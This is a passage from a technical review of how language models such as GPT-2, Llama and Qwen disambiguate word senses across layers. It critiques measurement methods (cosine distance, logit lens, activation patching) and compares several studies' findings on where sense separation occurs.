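|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.069 (0–3) | 0.215 (4–8) | 0.167 (9–11) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 (0–6) | 0.55 (7–16) | 0.48 (17–27) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 (0–14) | 0.63 (15–48) | 0.42 (49–63) |

The GPT-2 values are averages, the others are medians, and the layer ranges are in brackets.

They also used the logit lens to turn each vector into predictions for the next token, and compared the two sets of predictions by KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions and grows as they differ. The divergence rose throughout the layers, and in GPT-2 it averaged 2.1 in the early layers, 10.7 in the middle and 16.5 at the end. Scott and colleagues conclude that the vectors for the two senses partly converge again in late layers, where the model's predictions for them differ most.

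How to interpret this depends on where in the sentence they took the vectors, which by their description was at the ambiguous word. The two sentences they use to illustrate their method, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", are identical up to and including "bank". A left-to-right model therefore has identical vectors at "bank" in every layer, and the distance between them is zero.

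That pair isn't in their list of test sentences, but the list for the distance measurements has others with the same problem. One is "The crane waded through the shallow water" and "The crane lifted the steel beam". Another is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". Every pair had to pass a check that the model's next-token predictions differ between the two sentences. These pairs could pass only if the check used a position after the ambiguous word, and Scott and colleagues don't say which position they used.

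The problem also affects pairs with different openings. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the model has processed only "The" before it reaches "bank". The distance between that "bank" vector and the one in "I need to go to the bank to deposit money" reflects that one follows a single word and the other a longer phrase. It can't measure the difference between a riverbank and a financial institution.

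As a control, Scott and colleagues measured distances for words in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the median distance was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for the ambiguous words. Word order alone therefore can't explain the distances for the ambiguous words. But the reordered sentences share nearly all their words, so their distances should be smaller even if ambiguity has no effect. A fairer control would use one word with the same sense in two unrelated sentences.

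### Correcting for context and for the shape of the space

Any word's vector changes with its surroundings. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared many occurrences of the same word in BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo. In all three, the word's vectors were less alike in deeper layers. The words whose vectors varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which suggests that variety of context affects a word's vector more than its number of senses does.

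Ethayarajh also found that the vectors occupy a narrow cone instead of pointing in all directions. In GPT-2, two random words have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 through much of the network and almost 1 after the last layer. When all vectors point nearly the same way, every distance is small. So a distance of 0.167 in a late layer could be larger, relative to the distance between random words, than a distance of 0.215 in a middle layer. Scott and colleagues didn't correct for this. They argue that the cone is narrowest in the middle layers of left-to-right models, which would strengthen their result, but Ethayarajh's figures for GPT-2 show the opposite.

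Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, address both problems. They took 100 English words with two unrelated meanings, with ten sentences for each meaning. Their similarity measure is 90 minus the angle between two vectors in degrees. If $s$ is the average similarity between occurrences of the word and $b$ the average between random words from the same sentences, the disambiguation score is

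$$D = (s_{\text{same}} - b_{\text{same}}) - (s_{\text{cross}} - b_{\text{cross}}),$$

where "same" refers to pairs of sentences with the same meaning and "cross" to pairs with different meanings. Suppose that two uses of "bank" are 40 degrees apart when the meaning is the same and 55 degrees apart when it differs, while random words are 70 degrees apart in both cases. The score is $(50-20)-(35-20) = 15$. A word whose vector changes a lot with context but not with meaning would score 0.

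The best layer varied widely between models:

| Model | Layers run before the highest score | Share of the model's depth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 7 of 12 | 58% | 18.5 |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 of 12 | 75% | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 of 48 | 100% | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 of 28 | 21% | 16.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 of 32 | 19% | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 of 28 | 29% | 14.0 |

The Llama and Qwen scores peak early and then fall, so in these families the narrow cone doesn't fully explain the late decline that Scott and colleagues observed. But in GPT-2 Large and XL the score is highest after the last layer, so the decline isn't a general property of language models.

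Both studies tested Llama-3.2-3B, but the corrected score peaks earlier in the model. It is highest after six layers, a depth Scott and colleagues would call early, while their uncorrected distances are largest between layers 7 and 16. The studies also used different sentences, so the correction may not explain the whole difference.

DeBERTa-v3-large, a relative of BERT with only 434 million parameters, had the highest score, 25.3. It can use words on both sides of the ambiguous one. GPT-4o wrote the sentences, and if some of them give the clue after the ambiguous word, the left-to-right models had less context for working out its meaning.

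### Why predictions can diverge while vectors draw closer

Two vectors can be close together and still produce very different predictions. Suppose the vectors are (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the first coordinate raises the scores of all next words equally, and the second adds three times its value to the score of one word and subtracts the same amount from the score of another. The cosine distance between the vectors is only 0.02. But the first vector makes one word about 400 times as likely as the other, and the second reverses that ratio, which gives a KL divergence of about 6. Cosine distance depends on every coordinate, whereas the prediction depends only on those that change the scores relative to each other.

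A program that compares only vectors from the last layer could therefore miss a distinction that the model uses. For this reason, the *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) recommends looking at measurements from every layer.

The growing difference in predictions is less surprising. Later layers turn the residual stream into a prediction of the next token, so logit lens predictions should be clearer there, and clearer predictions can differ more. The next word depends on grammar and topic as well as sense. A model could predict different words after "I check my watch" and "I will watch" simply because the first "watch" is a noun and the second is a verb.

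Scott and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the late vectors still matter. They copied the vector at the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other, then counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the first sentence. In GPT-2, about 34% matched for early layers, 78% for middle layers and 97% for late layers.

The 97% is almost inevitable. After the last layer, the prediction at a position depends only on the vector there, so replacing that vector with the one from the other sentence must reproduce that sentence's prediction. A patch that late can't affect any other position, so Scott and colleagues must have read the predictions at the patched word. The figure for the middle layers is more informative because it shows that, by that depth, the ambiguous word's vector already contains most of the context GPT-2 uses to predict the next word. But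 the patch transfers all of that context at once, so it doesn't isolate the word's sense.

Scott and colleagues also set the residual stream to zero at one layer at a time. In GPT-2 and Qwen, doing this in an early layer removed nearly all the distance between the two uses. In Llama, it removed no more than about 14% of the distance at any depth, but nearly all the difference in predictions. They found no feature of the models' design that explains the contrast. Zeroing the stream erases the word itself along with its sense, so a large effect doesn't show that a layer is needed specifically for disambiguation.

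### When later words need the sense

If a model settles a word's sense in a late layer, that may be too late for the words that follow. In any layer, an attention head reads the vectors at earlier positions as they are before that layer runs. If "bank" acquires its sense in layer 30, a later word can't use that information in layer 15. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) proposes that some misunderstandings happen because later words read the ambiguous word's vector before its sense is settled.

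In one experiment, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B received short prompts in which, for example, a speaker with a fishing rod sees a bank. In one version the question was whether the bank was a geographical feature, and in another it was whether the bank was a financial institution. The model had to answer both correctly to score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The model was much less accurate when the prompt also included up to five unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, even though the clue, such as the fishing rod, was still there.

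The logit lens, applied at the end of the question, showed no difference between correct and incorrect answers until the middle of the network. The eventual answer became identifiable around layer 20 of 42. Blocking attention to the clue, five layers at a time, lowered accuracy only when the blocked layers were in roughly the first half of the model. Blocking attention to the unrelated sentences raised accuracy, also only in the early layers.

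Blocking the clue cut it off from every other token, including those in the question, so some of the loss could have come from question tokens that would have attended to "fishing rod" directly, without going through "bank". In another experiment, Lepori and colleagues tested the ambiguous word itself by copying its vector into a new prompt that made the model describe it. When the text included unrelated sentences, the description matched the right sense only at a later layer. Descriptions were also worse overall for the questions that the model got wrong. Both results fit the proposed explanation and suggest that the depth at which a model settles a sense isn't fixed even for a single word.

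### Why estimates of the depth differ

In BERT, Yun and colleagues found a feature that separates "left" as a verb from its other uses after two to four layers, while most other studies point to the middle of the network or later. These estimates come from different models, kinds of context and measures:

| Source | Model | Context available | Measure | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | BERT | Both sides | Activation of one feature | After 2 to 4 of 12 layers |
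| Ma and colleagues | BERT Base | Both sides | Corrected angle | After 7 of 12 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Left side | Corrected angle | After 6 of 28 |
| Scott and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Left side | Uncorrected cosine distance | Layers 7 to 16 of 28 |
| Minegishi and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Whole sentence, at a second mention | Change of strongest feature | From about the sixth of 12 |
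| Rivière and Trott | Pythia-410M | Cue directly before | Match with human ratings | After the last of 24 |
| Lepori and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Clue in an earlier sentence | Effect of blocking the clue | First half of 42 |

Seeing the words on both sides probably helps a model separate a word's meanings, but does not necessarily make the separation happen earlier. BERT Base, which sees both sides, separates unrelated meanings best at 58% of its depth, while Llama-3.2-3B, which sees only the preceding words, does so at 21%. BERT's access to "America" in "he left America" therefore may not explain the early result for "left".

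Layer numbers are also misleading across models of different sizes. Four layers are a third of BERT, while six layers are about a fifth of Llama-3.2-3B. The middle layers of Qwen2.5-32B begin at layer 15, after more layers than BERT has in total. The share of a model's depth is useful for comparing stages of processing, but the number of layers limits how many successive steps a computation can have.

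Even within one model, the best layer depends on the measure. Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024), in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, used Spanish sentence pairs that differ only in the words after the noun, such as "aceite de oliva" (olive oil) and "aceite de motor" (motor oil). Because those words settle the noun's sense, they could test only bidirectional models, which use context on both sides of a word. In BETO, a 12-layer Spanish version of BERT, cosine distance best distinguished same-sense from different-sense pairs after layer 6, counting from 1. Its match with human ratings was highest after layer 12, with an $R^2$ of 0.36, but had already reached 0.35 after layer 7.

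In later layers, the match with human ratings levelled off in BERT and RoBERTa models but fell again in ALBERT models. A similar comparison in English showed a weaker contrast, so the pattern may depend on the language or the training data as well as the model design.

A single feature can separate two senses of a word well before the cosine distance between their vectors becomes large. Suppose the vectors for two uses of a word share a component of length 10, and a perpendicular feature for one sense has strength 3 in one vector and 0 in the other. The feature identifies the sense perfectly, but the cosine distance is only 0.04. If the shared component shrinks to 3 in a later layer, the distance rises to 0.29 even though the feature hasn't changed. Cosine distance therefore peaks at the layer where differences in context make up the largest share of the vector, which may be well after the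 layer where the sense first becomes available.

Finally, recognizing "left" as a verb is a matter of grammar, which seems to be easier than telling apart meanings that share a part of speech. Ma and colleagues chose half of their words so that the two meanings belong to different parts of speech, as with "fly". Models separated these meanings better than those that share a part of speech, such as two nouns. (The paper's conclusion states the reverse, apparently by mistake.) In nearly all the models they tested in English, this advantage was most reliable in an earlier layer than the one with the highest overall score. The difference between the early layers found for "left" and the later ones found for words like "bank" may therefore reflect two different tasks.

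### What the first layer can settle

A model can in principle settle the sense of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" in its first layer. "Marinated" suggests food in almost any context, so its embedding is enough, and an attention head can copy that information to the noun. In GPT-2 and Llama, the MLP runs after attention and can combine the two words in the same layer. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the MLP can't combine the words until the second layer. Some neurons in GPT-2's first layer also respond to the general topic of the preceding text, which could help when no single neighbouring word is decisive.

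A model that can do this doesn't necessarily do it. The evidence that the heads in the first layer of Pythia-410M do is mainly that they attend to the cue, and removing them made almost no difference by the last layer. When Llama-2-7B puts a split word back together, attention in the second layer matters most, not attention in the first.

More layers should help when the cue isn't usable on its own. The tokenizer may have split the cue into pieces that the model must first combine, or the cue may itself be ambiguous. Sometimes the sense depends on how several words fit together. In "She fed the lamb" the lamb is an animal, but in "She fed them the lamb" it is probably meat. Copying "fed" to the noun isn't enough to distinguish the two senses, because the model also has to work out who is eating.

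A model that uses only preceding context cannot settle the sense of an ambiguous word at that word if the cue comes later, however many layers it has. In "by the left hand", the model can rule out the political sense of "left" only when it reaches "hand". It then has to represent the correct sense at "hand" or a later word, because the vector at "left" can no longer change.
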